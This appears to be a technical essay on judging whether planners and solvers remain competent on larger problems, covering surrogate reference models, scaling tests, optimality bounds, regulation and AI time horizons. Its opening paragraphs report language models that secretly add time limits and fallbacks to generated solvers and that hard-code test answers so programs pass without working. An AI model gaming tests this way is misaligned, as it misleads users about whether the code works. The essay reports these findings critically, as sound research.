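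A planner doesn't help if the files it reads contain errors. *PDDLCoder* (2026) presents an agent that writes formal files, checks them with tools and corrects them. It solved 89.6% of its test problems, compared with 70% to 75% for two methods in which the model plans directly. Two earlier systems that also write formal files solved only 35% and 45%.

Some errors in model-written solvers appear only on large instances. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026) reports that models often add their own time limits to the code, which cut the search short without warning. They also add a fallback that passes hard instances from a professional solver to a simple hand-written loop. If the hidden limit is ten seconds and every test instance takes two seconds, the program passes all the tests. On a larger instance that needs a minute, it stops early, and the user may blame the solver.

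A model can even write the answer to the test instance into its program. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,000 cases in which a model reasoned and then wrote a program to solve a problem. In 85% of them, the model did some of the solving in its reasoning, although it had been told to leave the solving to the program. On a meeting-planning task, the effort spent on solving in the reasoning nearly tripled from the smallest third of problems to the largest, while accuracy fell from 70% to 51%.

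Most programs then computed the answer again, but 9% copied all or part of it from the reasoning. When the reasoning had reached a wrong answer, none of the 19 programs that just printed it was correct, while 32% of those that searched independently found the right answer. Programs that printed a right answer passed the test but would be useless on any other instance. The researchers removed nearly all of the unwanted solving in the reasoning, without losing accuracy, by hiding the problem's numbers until the program ran.

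Once the program is sound, someone still has to choose a solver and settings that suit the problem's size. *OR-License* (2026) compared agents with a human expert on practical optimisation tasks. The agents used a general-purpose solver in 78% of tasks, compared with 93.5% for the expert. They relied more often than the expert on simple rules that build a solution one choice at a time, such as the nearest-neighbour rule for routes.

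An agent can also write a new solver. In *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances* (2026), one such solver improved the best-known results for all ten instances in one family of factory-scheduling problems. The commercial solver CP Optimizer did better than the agent's solver on another family, in which processing takes much longer than transport.

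*Synthesizing Feature Extractors* (2026) uses the agent more narrowly, to write code that measures features of each instance. A selector then uses those features to choose among five established solvers. The selector can learn only from differences between the solvers that show up in its training instances. If all five solvers finish the small instances in a second, those instances provide little information about which one will finish on a problem a hundred times larger.

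## Predicting solver quality on a network not yet tried

To score the truck's solver on a new road network, an engineer needs to know what rewards a reference solver would earn there. The optimal policy would be a better standard, but nobody knows it for a very large network. A slow reference solver may not finish before the truck has to leave, so Israelsen and colleagues use a surrogate model to predict the reference solver's rewards from a few features of the network.

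### Replacing the reference with a prediction

The first three steps take place in advance, when there is plenty of computing time, and the last three take place before a delivery on a new network.

1. The engineer chooses a reference solver and a set of training networks.
2. The reference solver plans for each training network, and a simulated truck follows its policy many times. The engineer records the total reward of every run.
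3. The engineer fits a model that takes features of a network and predicts the mean and spread of those totals.
4. The truck's own solver, the candidate, makes many simulated deliveries on the new network.
5. The model predicts what the reference would have earned there.
6. The solver-quality formula compares the candidate's simulated rewards with the reference's predicted ones.

Only the second step runs the reference solver. The fourth step can still be slow because the candidate has to plan every simulated delivery in full. If each decision takes a quarter of a second and each delivery takes 25 decisions, 100 simulated deliveries take about ten minutes.

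The method is most useful to a company that faces many networks of ordinary size and has no time to run the reference on each. It's much less suited to a network too large for the reference to solve. The reference must be able to solve every training network, so a network it can't solve is probably larger than all of them. The model then has to extrapolate, and nobody can run the reference to check the prediction.

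### Predicting running times

The method comes from empirical hardness models, which predict how long a solver will take on a particular problem. Leyton-Brown and colleagues developed them for combinatorial auctions, where a solver must find the best set of compatible bids. *Algorithm Runtime Prediction* (Hutter, Xu and colleagues, 2012) traces related work back to the 1990s, including a study that predicted how the performance of three planning algorithms depended on problem size.

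Hutter and colleagues compared methods for predicting running time on 11 algorithms and 35 collections of problems. Random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, did best overall. In one test, they predicted the running times of MiniSat, a program that looks for a way to make a logical formula true. Those times varied by almost six orders of magnitude across a mixture of competition problems, and the forests' predictions were typically off by less than a factor of three.

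That accuracy applies to new problems similar to those used in training. The researchers split each collection into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, so the training and test problems covered about the same range of sizes. The factor of three therefore may not hold for problems larger than any in the training set.

The error could be much greater. Ridge regression, the method that Leyton-Brown and colleagues had settled on, fits a smooth curve to the data. On one very mixed collection, a few unusual problems led to such extreme predictions that the typical error was 270 million orders of magnitude. Random forests avoid such extremes because they average running times from the training data, but for the same reason they can't predict a time longer than the longest one in that data. In the main comparison, the researchers stopped any run that reached an hour and counted it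 as an hour, so a forest trained on those times would predict at most an hour for a problem that needs a week.

*Benchmarking in Optimization* (2020) notes that extrapolation depends on testing suitable instances and measuring suitable features. Hutter and colleagues' results show how much the features can matter. The table gives the typical factor by which random forests mispredicted the running time, first with only the simplest features, such as the number of variables or cities, and then with all the features.

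| Solver and problems | Simplest features | All features |
|---|---|---|
| MiniSat, hardware verification | 12.6 | 1.5 |
| CPLEX, wildlife corridors | 5.9 | 3.0 |
| LKH, random travelling-salesman maps | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| CPLEX, woodpecker conservation | 1.05 | 1.05 |

Simple features were enough for the woodpecker problems but not for hardware verification. The full feature set included measurements from short trial runs, such as 20 brief local searches on each travelling-salesman map. An engineer could similarly simulate a few hundred truck trips on the new map and count how many reach the goal within the search depth.

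### A surrogate trained on 8 to 35 intersections

The truck's surrogate used much less information. Israelsen and colleagues generated 500 random networks with 8 to 35 intersections, a range limited by their computing power. They dropped 159 that had too many roads or placed the truck too close to the goal or the gang, leaving 341 for training.

The 45-intersection map is well outside this range. It has 2,025 joint positions of truck and gang, compared with 1,225 on the largest possible training network. The researchers used the surrogate only on the 13-intersection map, so the method's accuracy on a larger network is untested.

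The surrogate consists of two small neural networks, one for the mean reward and one for the spread. Because of their design, each network's predictions follow a straight line beyond a certain number of intersections. Rewards in the training data fell only slightly with size, so if the reference did tolerably up to 35 intersections and then failed abruptly at 40, the surrogate would probably still predict a gentle decline.

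The predictor has only two inputs, the number of intersections and the probability that the truck goes where intended. It therefore makes the same prediction for a five-by-five grid and a single street of 25 intersections, although the goal is 8 roads away in the grid and 24 on the street. The researchers acknowledge that such differences probably matter.

Leaving out the distance affects the score even on small networks, because the candidate runs on the actual map while the prediction is for an average map of that size. Suppose the candidate is identical to the reference, so it should always score 1. It averages 500 points on an easy map and −1,500 on a hard one, but the surrogate predicts −500 for both. With the spreads and reward range from the earlier example, the candidate scores 1.40 on the easy map and 0.60 on the hard one because of the difficulty of the maps, not the quality of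 the solver.

This may also explain a result that the researchers offer as support for their measures. They plotted the 341 networks by solver quality and outcome assessment, and found that successful deliveries were more common where both were high. But according to the appendix, the reference solver made these deliveries. If so, the differences in solver quality can't come from differences between solvers. They more likely reflect maps that were easier or harder than the surrogate predicted, which would correlate with success and failure.

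The surrogate's prediction errors were large in both training and validation. The researchers attribute this mainly to how unpredictable the deliveries are, and argue that the errors matter less because the candidate and the reference often earn very different rewards. That argument is reasonable for a clearly bad candidate, but less reassuring for one that scores near 1, where the difference in rewards is small and a prediction error could easily hide or reverse it.

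### When the reference also fails

The paper describes the reference solver in two ways. In the main text, it has a search depth of 8 and a penalty of 100 points for each step short of the goal. In the appendix on training the surrogate, the depth is 3 and the penalty is 200. The researchers may have trained two surrogates, or one description may be wrong.

If the reference had a depth of 3, the earlier result on the smaller map is weaker evidence that a shallow search can do well there. In that result, a depth-3 candidate scored close to a reference that was supposed to have a depth of 8. The researchers would instead have compared a depth-3 solver with a prediction for a depth-3 solver, so a score near 1 would be unsurprising.

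Different penalties would also distort the score. A candidate that takes ten steps loses 1,000 points at the lower penalty and 2,000 at the higher one. If the surrogate were trained with the higher penalty and the candidate evaluated with the lower one, a candidate identical to the reference would score about 1.40.

On the 45-intersection map, a reference with depth 3 would be a poor standard. The depth sweep skipped 3, but depth 4 did badly and even depth 1 did worse than depth 25. Suppose a good solver would average 500 points on a large network, while the shallow reference and an equally shallow candidate both average −1,500. Even if the surrogate predicts the reference's rewards perfectly, the candidate would score 1 against the shallow reference, compared with 0.20 against the good solver.

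An outcome assessment would give some protection, because the low rewards would lower the delivery's predicted outcome. However, a dispatcher who sees a solver quality of 1 next to a poor outcome assessment would conclude that the solver is fine and the map is too hard. Cancelling the delivery would be the right decision, but the company would see no reason to replace the solver, which was the real cause of the problem.

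With an inaccurate surrogate, a bad candidate can also get a low score solely because of prediction error. If the surrogate predicts −500 for a reference that would really earn −1,500, the same candidate scores 0.60. If it predicts −2,500, the candidate scores 1.40 and appears better than the reference.

Israelsen and colleagues recognised part of this problem in 2018, writing that the reference could be optimal or "abysmal" and would probably do very poorly on some unseen tasks. They recommended that the surrogate output its uncertainty to indicate where users could trust it.

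The second neural network in the 2025 version predicts how much rewards vary from one delivery to the next, not how reliable the surrogate's predictions are. On a typical 20-intersection network, rewards may vary widely even though the surrogate predicts that variation accurately. On a 45-intersection network, it could predict a narrow spread without any data to support it.

For conditions unlike the training data, Israelsen and colleagues suggest Gaussian processes or Bayesian neural networks. Their predictions usually become less certain as a new network gets further from the training examples, which would at least flag the 45-intersection map as unfamiliar. But how quickly a Gaussian process's uncertainty grows depends on how smoothly rewards changed among the smaller networks, so it could still underestimate the chance of a sudden failure. It also wouldn't detect a bad reference solver,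 because it can predict a solver's rewards accurately and with little uncertainty even when that solver performs badly.

### A study with 255 supervisors

The 2025 paper also details a study of whether such scores help people, apparently the dispatch experiment with 40 deliveries described earlier. The researchers recruited 255 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. A control group saw no self-assessment, and the others saw one or both measures expressed in words.

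Participants earned money for successful deliveries. They paid a heavy penalty for authorising a delivery that ended in capture and a light one for cancelling. People who saw both measures did significantly better than the other groups, completing more deliveries on average. They also reported slightly more trust in the truck.

People's decisions are stronger evidence than the trust they reported. Israelsen and Ahmed (2018), in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, describe earlier research in which feedback on a system's performance raised people's stated trust without a matching change in their behaviour. The small rise in trust is not a drawback here, since the deliveries were difficult and often failed. Israelsen and colleagues report similar findings from a related study that one of them co-wrote. That study included randomly generated self-assessments for comparison,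 which makes it less likely that people benefit merely from seeing some kind of report.

The study didn't test whether the scores remain useful on larger networks. It used the same set of random networks as the surrogate, so no map had more than 35 intersections. The planning software also stayed the same, so participants never had to recognise a solver that had worked on small maps but failed on larger ones. On a larger map with a misleading score near 1, people who had learned to rely on the scores might do worse than people who had never seen them. Israelsen and Ahmed call this kind of over-reliance misuse.

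### Predicting the outcome without a reference

To decide on one delivery, a dispatcher may only need to predict how this truck, with this solver, will do on this map, not whether another solver would do better. That prediction doesn't require a reference solver or an extrapolation of its rewards.

Conformal prediction can make such predictions with a guarantee. Suppose an engineer simulates 99 deliveries on the new map and sorts their total rewards from lowest to highest. If the next delivery comes from the same process, its total is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible places in the order. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of matching or beating the tenth-lowest total. This holds for any reward distribution, including the truck's, which has separate clusters for arrival and capture.

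Israelsen and colleagues describe a related method by Guyer and Dietterich for policies in Markov decision processes. The user chooses a target range for the total reward over a given number of steps, and the method estimates the probability that the total will fall in that range. The estimates are calibrated, so about 80% of the cases given an estimate of 80% should fall in the range. The method does not compare the solver with any standard.

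The guarantee applies only if the 99 deliveries come from the same process as the new one. Deliveries run on small networks therefore can't support a guarantee for a large one, but the engineer can simulate deliveries on the large network instead, provided the simulator is accurate. Even then, low rewards could be due to a bad solver or a hard map, and the guarantee doesn't distinguish between the two.

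An engineer can check such probabilities after the fact with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. A lower score is better. Suppose the software predicts a 90% chance of success for every delivery. If 90% of deliveries succeed on small maps, the score is 0.09. If only 40% succeed on large maps and the prediction stays the same, the score rises to 0.49. Correcting the prediction to 40% would lower the score to 0.24, but just as many deliveries would fail.

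*Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* applies a generalised form of outcome assessment to an uncrewed aircraft on a surveillance mission with several targets. This form sorts outcomes into ranked classes instead of adding up points, and it detected changes in the aircraft's ability to achieve mission-critical outcomes. For the truck, the classes could be captured, still on the road, delivered late and delivered on time. A dispatcher could then see whether a solver on a large map tends to leave the truck waiting on the road or drive it into the gang, which a single reward total can't show.

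### Tracking the assumptions behind the design

A planner can also check whether its designers' assumptions still hold. *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, by Cao, Gautam and colleagues, presents such a method, which lets a robot evaluate its performance before, during and after a task.

For the truck, one useful assumption to track would be that the search can reach the goal. Before departure, software can count the roads on the shortest route to the goal and compare that number with the search depth. If the depth is 9 and the goal is 12 roads away, no simulated trip can arrive, and the software would detect this without a reference solver, a surrogate or any simulated deliveries. Passing this check would be necessary but not sufficient, since noise and detours can make a trip much longer than the shortest route.

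Israelsen and colleagues describe systems that reassess the outcome during a task if events seem very unlikely under the planner's model. This would help if the gang started to behave differently, but not if the search was too shallow. On a larger map, the truck can wait at an intersection because the goal is beyond the search's range, even though the roads, the gang and the truck's movements all match the model. The system would not reassess in this case because nothing unlikely has happened.

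Another approach is to add a second model that evaluates the self-assessment model. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich do this in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self Assessment via Meta Assessment* and report that the second model can discriminate well even when the first does much worse. But if both models learned only from small networks, the second may be just as unreliable as the first on a large one.

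## Testing across sizes and checking at the size of use

The truck's surrogate was trained on networks of up to 35 intersections, and nobody compared its predictions with results on larger networks. An engineer can include that comparison in the test by setting the largest maps aside and using the smaller maps to predict the results on them before running the solver there.

### Growth curves and a held-back size

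Pushak, Mu and Hoos, in *Empirical Scaling Analyzer*, turn this idea into a procedure for running times:

1. The engineer runs the solver on many instances of each size and takes the median time at each size.
2. A program fits several rival curves to the smaller sizes only. Typical candidates are a power curve ($a n^b$), an exponential curve ($a b^n$) and a root-exponential curve ($a b^{\sqrt n}$), which grows faster than the first and slower than the second.
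3. The program extends each curve to the larger sizes and compares it with the measured times.
4. It repeats the fit on about 1,000 resampled versions of the data, which gives a 95% range for each prediction and each measured median. A curve passes if the two ranges overlap at more than 90% of the held-back sizes.

Their example is EAX, a solver for the travelling salesman problem. They fitted the curves to maps with 500 to 1,500 cities and held back those with 2,000 to 4,500. The table gives times in seconds, calculated from the fitted curves.

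| Cities | Power | Root-exponential | Exponential | Measured median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 1,500 | 13.1 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.2 |
| 4,500 | 103 | 346 | about 2,200 | 303 to 767 |

The last measurement is a range because the best tour was unknown for some maps, so the time needed to find it was also unknown. The power curve fitted the small maps best, but at 4,500 cities it predicted at most about a third of the measured time. The root-exponential curve fitted the small maps less well but predicted times on the large ones much better.

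The same could happen with the truck. Suppose an engineer uses maps with 20 to 35 intersections to measure how many simulations per decision the truck needs to complete 90% of its deliveries. Two invented curves fit the results about equally well.

| Intersections | $n^2$ | $92 \times 1.077^n$ |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 400 | 406 |
| 25 | 625 | 588 |
| 30 | 900 | 852 |
| 35 | 1,225 | 1,234 |
| 45 | 2,025 | 2,591 |
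| 60 | 3,600 | 7,884 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 153,000 |

Up to 35 intersections, the curves differ by no more than 6%, which the noise in the deliveries would easily hide. At 100 intersections, they differ by a factor of 15. If 1,000 simulations take a quarter of a second, one curve predicts 2.5 seconds per decision and the other 38. At 45 intersections, the curves differ by 28%, so holding back a map of that size would help only if the engineer could measure the required number of simulations with an error well below 28%. At 60 intersections, a rough measurement would be enough to show which curve fits better.

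Pushak and colleagues also found an advantage in holding back a much larger size. They generated artificial running times from an exponential curve and checked how often their program wrongly accepted the root-exponential curve. It did so in 94.8% of trials when the held-back size was 2,500, and in 0.1% when it was 4,500.

They also compared two ways of dividing 500 runs at each size. The program accepted a wrong curve in 74% of trials with ten runs on each of 50 instances, and in 4% with one run on each of 500 instances. An engineer with time for 500 test deliveries at each size should therefore use 500 different maps rather than 50 maps ten times each.

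A test with too little data can rule out almost no growth curves. With ten instances per size, the top of the predicted range at size 4,500 was typically 247 times the bottom, so almost any measurement would have overlapped with it. A report that the data are consistent with slow growth should therefore state which faster curves the test ruled out.

A wrong curve can also pass the test when there is plenty of data. In another experiment, the true running time was the sum of two terms, one growing with the square of the size and the other with its fifth power. The second term overtook the first only at a size of about 2,700, but the program fitted its curves to sizes of up to 2,000. The wrong root-exponential curve matched the running times at the held-back sizes very well. The correct two-term curve also passed, so the test did not show which was right.

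Sometimes none of the candidate curves is right. Pushak and Hoos (2020), in *Advanced Statistical Analysis of Empirical Performance Scaling*, extended the method to instances of uneven size, which are more common in practice. They applied it to lingeling, a program that solves logical formulas, on formulas derived from five hardware circuits. For three of the circuits, both the power and the exponential curve predicted longer times than lingeling needed. For a fourth, even the better-fitting power curve predicted times that were too short.

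For the truck, the engineer should fit curves to the rewards, or to the resources needed to reach a fixed standard of delivery, as in the example above. Running time is the wrong measure because the truck's planner stops after 1,000 simulations on any map, so its time per decision hardly changes as maps grow and its plans get worse.

The number of intersections may also be the wrong measure of size. *Empirical Scaling Analyzer* lets users replace size with another feature that affects difficulty, as long as the other features stay constant or vary in the same way throughout. *Guidelines for Experimental Algorithmics in Network Analysis* (2019) gives the example of an algorithm whose running time may depend on a network's diameter, the longest of the shortest routes between its points. For the truck, the obvious measure to try is distance to the goal.

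Even with the right measure, a smooth curve can miss a sudden failure. If every move succeeds, a solver with a search depth of 9 can find a goal nine roads away but not one ten roads away. Tests at distances of four to nine roads might all go well, and a curve fitted to their results would not predict the failure at ten.

### Bounds on the best possible result

A growth curve is only a prediction, so once the engineer has the actual map, they can use a bound to check how far a plan might be from the best one. This doesn't require a reference solver.

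The best-known example is the Held-Karp bound for the travelling salesman problem. In any tour, each stop has two links, and at least two links connect any group of stops to the stops outside it. The bound is the length of the shortest solution that follows these rules but can use fractions of links. Every real tour follows the same rules, so the bound can't be greater than the length of the best tour. If a solver's tour is 105 km long and the bound is 100 km, the tour is at most 5% longer than the best one.

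Johnson, McGeoch and Rothberg (1996), in *Asymptotic experimental analysis for the Held-Karp traveling salesman bound*, report that computers could calculate the Held-Karp bound exactly for 30,000 stops or more and approximate it well for a million. On many types of random map, the best tour was on average less than 0.8% longer than the bound. On the more realistic TSPLIB instances, the gap was almost always below 2%.

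The bound doesn't get noticeably looser as the maps grow. On square maps, the University of Waterloo found average differences of 0.77% at 100 stops, 0.80% at 200 and 0.79% at 300. In its *Data for TSP Constant*, a curve fitted to further results levels off at about 0.6%. On maps whose opposite edges join up, so that no stop is near a border, the university measured 0.56% at 100 stops, 0.619% at 1,000 and 0.622% at 2,000.

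The bound is accurate enough to catch the failures of the learned route planners. BQ's tours of 10,000 stops were 24% longer than the best known ones, and an engineer with no reference tours would have found them about 25% longer than the bound.

A bad estimate of the optimum is worse than a loose bound. For $n$ random stops in a unit square, the length of the best tour approaches a constant times $\sqrt n$ as $n$ grows. Johnson and his co-authors put the constant at 0.7124, but researchers had commonly used 0.749 or 0.765. A tour 5% longer than the best one has a length of about $0.748\sqrt n$, so it would have looked optimal to someone using 0.749 and 2% better than optimal to someone using 0.765.

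A solver can look worse than it is when measured against the Held-Karp bound. The University of Bonn publishes a family of instances on which the ratio between the best tour and the bound approaches 4/3, so even a perfect solver would appear to be up to 33% from the optimum. These instances are also extremely hard to solve exactly. The exact solver Concorde took over a million times as long on one with 200 stops as on ordinary instances of similar size.

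Johnson notes in slides published by the US National Institute of Statistical Sciences that many problems have no computable bound of this kind. For a Markov decision process, an engineer can always get an upper bound on what any policy can earn by making the problem easier and solving the easier version. The average reward of the truck's policy in simulation gives a lower bound on what the best policy can earn, apart from sampling error. With a standard deviation of 1,000 points and 400 simulated deliveries, that error is usually less than 100 points.

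The simplest way to make the truck's problem easier is to remove the gang, which reduces a map with 1,000 intersections from a million states to 1,000. With a discount factor of 0.95, capture can score better than a very long drive, so the easier problem must also let the truck end its run at any time for −2,000 points. Otherwise, the best score in the easier problem could be lower than in the real one.

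On the street with the goal ten roads ahead, every move succeeds and the drive has a 10% risk of capture on the third step. Without the gang, the best policy earns −219 points. With the gang, a truck that drives earns −416 on average, and one that waits forever earns −4,000. Comparing these scores with −219 shows the engineer that driving is within about 200 points of the best possible result and that waiting may be 3,781 points short.

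This bound is too high by however much the gang reduces a perfect planner's result, and no fixed percentage limits that gap. The gap may be small on a map with many detours, but on a map where capture is certain, even an optimal policy will look bad against the bound.

Another approach keeps the gang in the problem but gives the planner the outcome of every chance event in advance. The engineer draws the slips and the gang's moves at random, finds the best route for each draw, and averages the results over many draws to get a bound. This works if the gang's moves don't depend on the truck's. The method handles large maps, but the bound gets looser with distance because knowing the outcomes in advance helps more on a longer trip.

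A long street without a gang shows how loose the bound can be. Each move succeeds with probability 0.7 and otherwise takes the truck the other way. A truck that knows a move will slip can choose to go back and end up moving forward, so it never loses a step. At a discount factor of 0.95, the bound is 680 points too high when the goal is two roads away, 1,330 at five roads and 1,778 at ten. The engineer can calculate both bounds and use the lower one, but a large gap between that bound and the solver's score could still mean either that the solver is bad or that the bound is loose.

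### Raising the search depth on the target map

A third check needs only the solver. The engineer runs it on the target map, then raises its search depth or simulation budget and sees whether its decisions change. If they don't, the original settings seem sufficient.

This check could have passed a failing solver on the 45-intersection map. Doubling the depth from 7 to 14 would have put it between 13 and 16, which both did badly. Israelsen and colleagues report solver-quality scores but not the actions chosen, so it is unknown whether the decisions at those depths agreed. The noisy street with a goal ten roads away shows how they could have. Even an exact evaluation of both plans favours waiting there at every depth from 5 to 10, so doubling the depth from 5 to 10 leaves the truck where it is.

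More simulations alone wouldn't help at those depths, so the increase in depth has to be large enough to bring new information into the search. A reasonable rule is to raise the depth until a fair share of the simulated trips reach the goal, then double it once more. The doubling matters because a depth can still be too shallow when some trips reach the goal. On the street, about a quarter of the trips that always head for the goal arrive within 16 steps, but 16 was still a bad depth on the larger map. Doubling it to 32 would probably have revealed the problem, since depths of 22 and more did well. Deeper searches take longer, but the engineer can run them before deployment, when there is no deadline.

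Monte Carlo tree search decisions also vary by chance. Suppose the engineer compares decisions at 200 positions. Two runs with identical settings disagree at 24 of them, and a run at twice the depth disagrees with the first at 28. The four extra disagreements are too few to show that depth matters. If the deeper run disagreed at 80, the engineer would have good reason to distrust the original depth.

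Some real disagreements are harmless because two routes can be equally good, so it is also worth simulating whole deliveries at both depths and comparing the rewards. A deeper search needs more simulations, so the engineer should raise the budget along with the depth, and then raise each separately to find out which one mattered.

The check compares the solver with itself, so it can't detect a mistake that both versions share. Comparing their rewards with a bound can reveal such a mistake. If both searches chose to wait forever, their decisions would match and they would pass the check, but their rewards on the street would be 3,781 points below the bound.

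### A statement of competence with its range

The engineer should claim only what these tests support. Saying "The truck's planner is 85% reliable" could lead people to use it anywhere. A more useful statement would be: "On networks with up to 60 intersections, one gang and a goal at most 12 roads away, the truck completes at least 85% of deliveries with a search depth of 30 and 5,000 simulations per decision."

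The evidence for such a claim has to come from maps near the size limit. If the truck completes 88 of 90 deliveries on small maps and 5 of 10 on maps near the limit, its overall success rate is 93%, which hides the 50% failure rate near the limit. If it completes 19 out of 19 near the limit, the engineer can claim a success rate of at least 85% there with 95% confidence, because a truck with a true rate of 85% would do that less than 5% of the time.

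The tests must also cover the limits in combination. Suppose the engineer tests nearby goals on maps with 60 intersections, and distant goals on maps with 20. Neither set of tests supports a claim about distant goals on maps with 60 intersections.

The statement should include the computing budget for the same reason it includes the map. Israelsen and colleagues point out that a model with finer steps in time and space may need more samples or time to reach a good policy. If a software update divides each road into three segments, the streets stay the same but the goal is three times as many steps away. The old statement then no longer applies.

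The software needs a rule for deliveries outside the range. It can refuse, before departure, any delivery that exceeds one of the stated limits. Instead of cancelling the delivery, it could then pass the job to a slower solver. Even value iteration would be practical at 45 intersections. It could also ask a dispatcher to plan the route.

Leaving the range during a delivery is harder to handle. A closed road may turn a ten-road trip into a 15-road trip, and the truck can't safely wait for help while the gang is moving. The limits should leave some room for detours, and the engineer has to test what the truck does when a detour exceeds them.

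In automated driving, the term for such limits is the **operational design domain**. Standard J3016, from the engineering body SAE International, defines it as the conditions under which a driving system is designed to function, which can include the type of road, the area, the weather and the time of day. Under J3016, a Level 3 system asks a human to take over at the boundary of these conditions, while a Level 4 system has to bring the vehicle to a low-risk state itself, for example by stopping in a safe place.

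An operational design domain does not guarantee performance outside it. That is sensible, but it protects people only if the vehicle can detect when it is leaving the domain. Designers know to look for conditions such as rain and road type. A planner's limits are easier to overlook, because a street 20 roads from the goal looks the same as one five roads away.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act addresses this less directly. As adopted in 2024, its Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, to perform consistently throughout their lifetime, and to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the accuracy that the provider tested and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it.

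Neither article mentions problem size or requires a system to refuse work outside its tested range. A provider that has tested only on small networks but knows its customers have large ones should foresee use at the larger size, so the instructions should arguably at least warn about it. The user could still choose to proceed despite a warning, whereas a refusal rule would stop the truck.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published on 24 July 2026, amended the Act. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the amendment postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products under certain EU safety laws. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the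 same two dates.

The rules for a road planner depend on where it runs. The Act's list of stand-alone high-risk uses includes safety components in the management of road traffic, so a planner in a city's traffic control centre could fall under the 2027 date. The Act leaves motor vehicles, including the truck, mainly to the EU's vehicle laws. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Articles 102 to 109 require the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes further rules under those laws. Article 15 therefore doesn't bind the truck's manufacturer directly.

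### Time horizons for general AI systems

A general-purpose AI model handles many kinds of task, so no single feature, like the number of intersections, can measure the size of them all. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, instead measures a task's size by how long it takes a human. As foxphilip explains in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, researchers time human experts on a range of tasks, estimate how the model's chance of success depends on those times, and find the task length at which that chance is 50%. This length is the model's **time horizon**.

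METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), concludes that the abilities models need for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, and that the update added tasks estimated to take people far longer than the original ones. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time for 2019 to 2025 at about seven months.

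A model fails half the tasks that are as long as its horizon. For many uses, the task length at which it rarely fails matters more, and this can be far shorter. A February 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 put its horizon at 14.5 hours for 50% success and about one hour for 80%. If the usual S-shaped (logistic) curve through those two points also held at higher success rates, the horizon for 95% success would be about three minutes.

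Accumulating errors alone wouldn't produce such a wide spread. If the model had the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours would imply an 80% horizon of 4.7 hours. The actual 80% horizon is much shorter, which suggests that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty, so the model fails some short tasks and completes some very long ones. A user can't tell from the horizon whether a new task will be easy or hard for the model.

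The human times also need careful interpretation. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR sets a task's length by taking the geometric mean of the successful completion times. If two people finish in one hour and four hours, the task counts as two hours long, even if three others gave up. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that the times are closer to what a new employee or freelancer would need than to what someone who knows the project would need. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

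The November update also included tasks requiring judgement, according to Newsroom America. Models designed new tests for AI systems, but METR's staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. A long time horizon on tasks with easily checked results therefore doesn't show that models can do equally long work whose results are hard to check.

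Estimates of time horizons also have the extrapolation problem. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most tasks in the original calculation took people eight hours or less. METR had added tasks by then, but very long ones were still scarce. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that there were few tasks of the longest kind and that many of their human times were guesses. Without enough tasks that the best models fail, the data can't show where their limit lies. The longer tasks in the November update should help.

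### Demand levels instead of length

Two tasks can each take a person two hours even if one requires difficult logic and the other a lot of specialist knowledge. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes each task by several demands instead of by how long it takes. The resulting collection, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), contains 16,108 text questions from 20 benchmarks, each rated on 18 scales (*Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, 2026). A rating of 0 means the question hardly requires the ability being rated, and 5+ means it requires more than the highest level the scale describes.

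Researchers can then see how a model's success falls as each demand rises. The model's ability on each scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, and these abilities together form a profile. Suppose a model has an ability of 4 in knowledge and 2 in logical reasoning. It will probably do well on a task that requires levels 3 and 1, and badly on one that requires levels 1 and 4, even if both take a person two hours. *General Scales* also reports that a predictor trained on the demand levels predicts well which questions a model will answer correctly, including questions from tasks and benchmarks that were not in its training data.

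The scales may be too coarse to capture differences in size. Stacking 200 blocks requires much the same reasoning as stacking 20, so a rater could give both tasks the same level for logic, even though the plan for 200 is about ten times as long and has many more chances for error. The ability levels are also based on a 50% success threshold, so we should expect a model to fail almost half the time on a task rated just within its ability.
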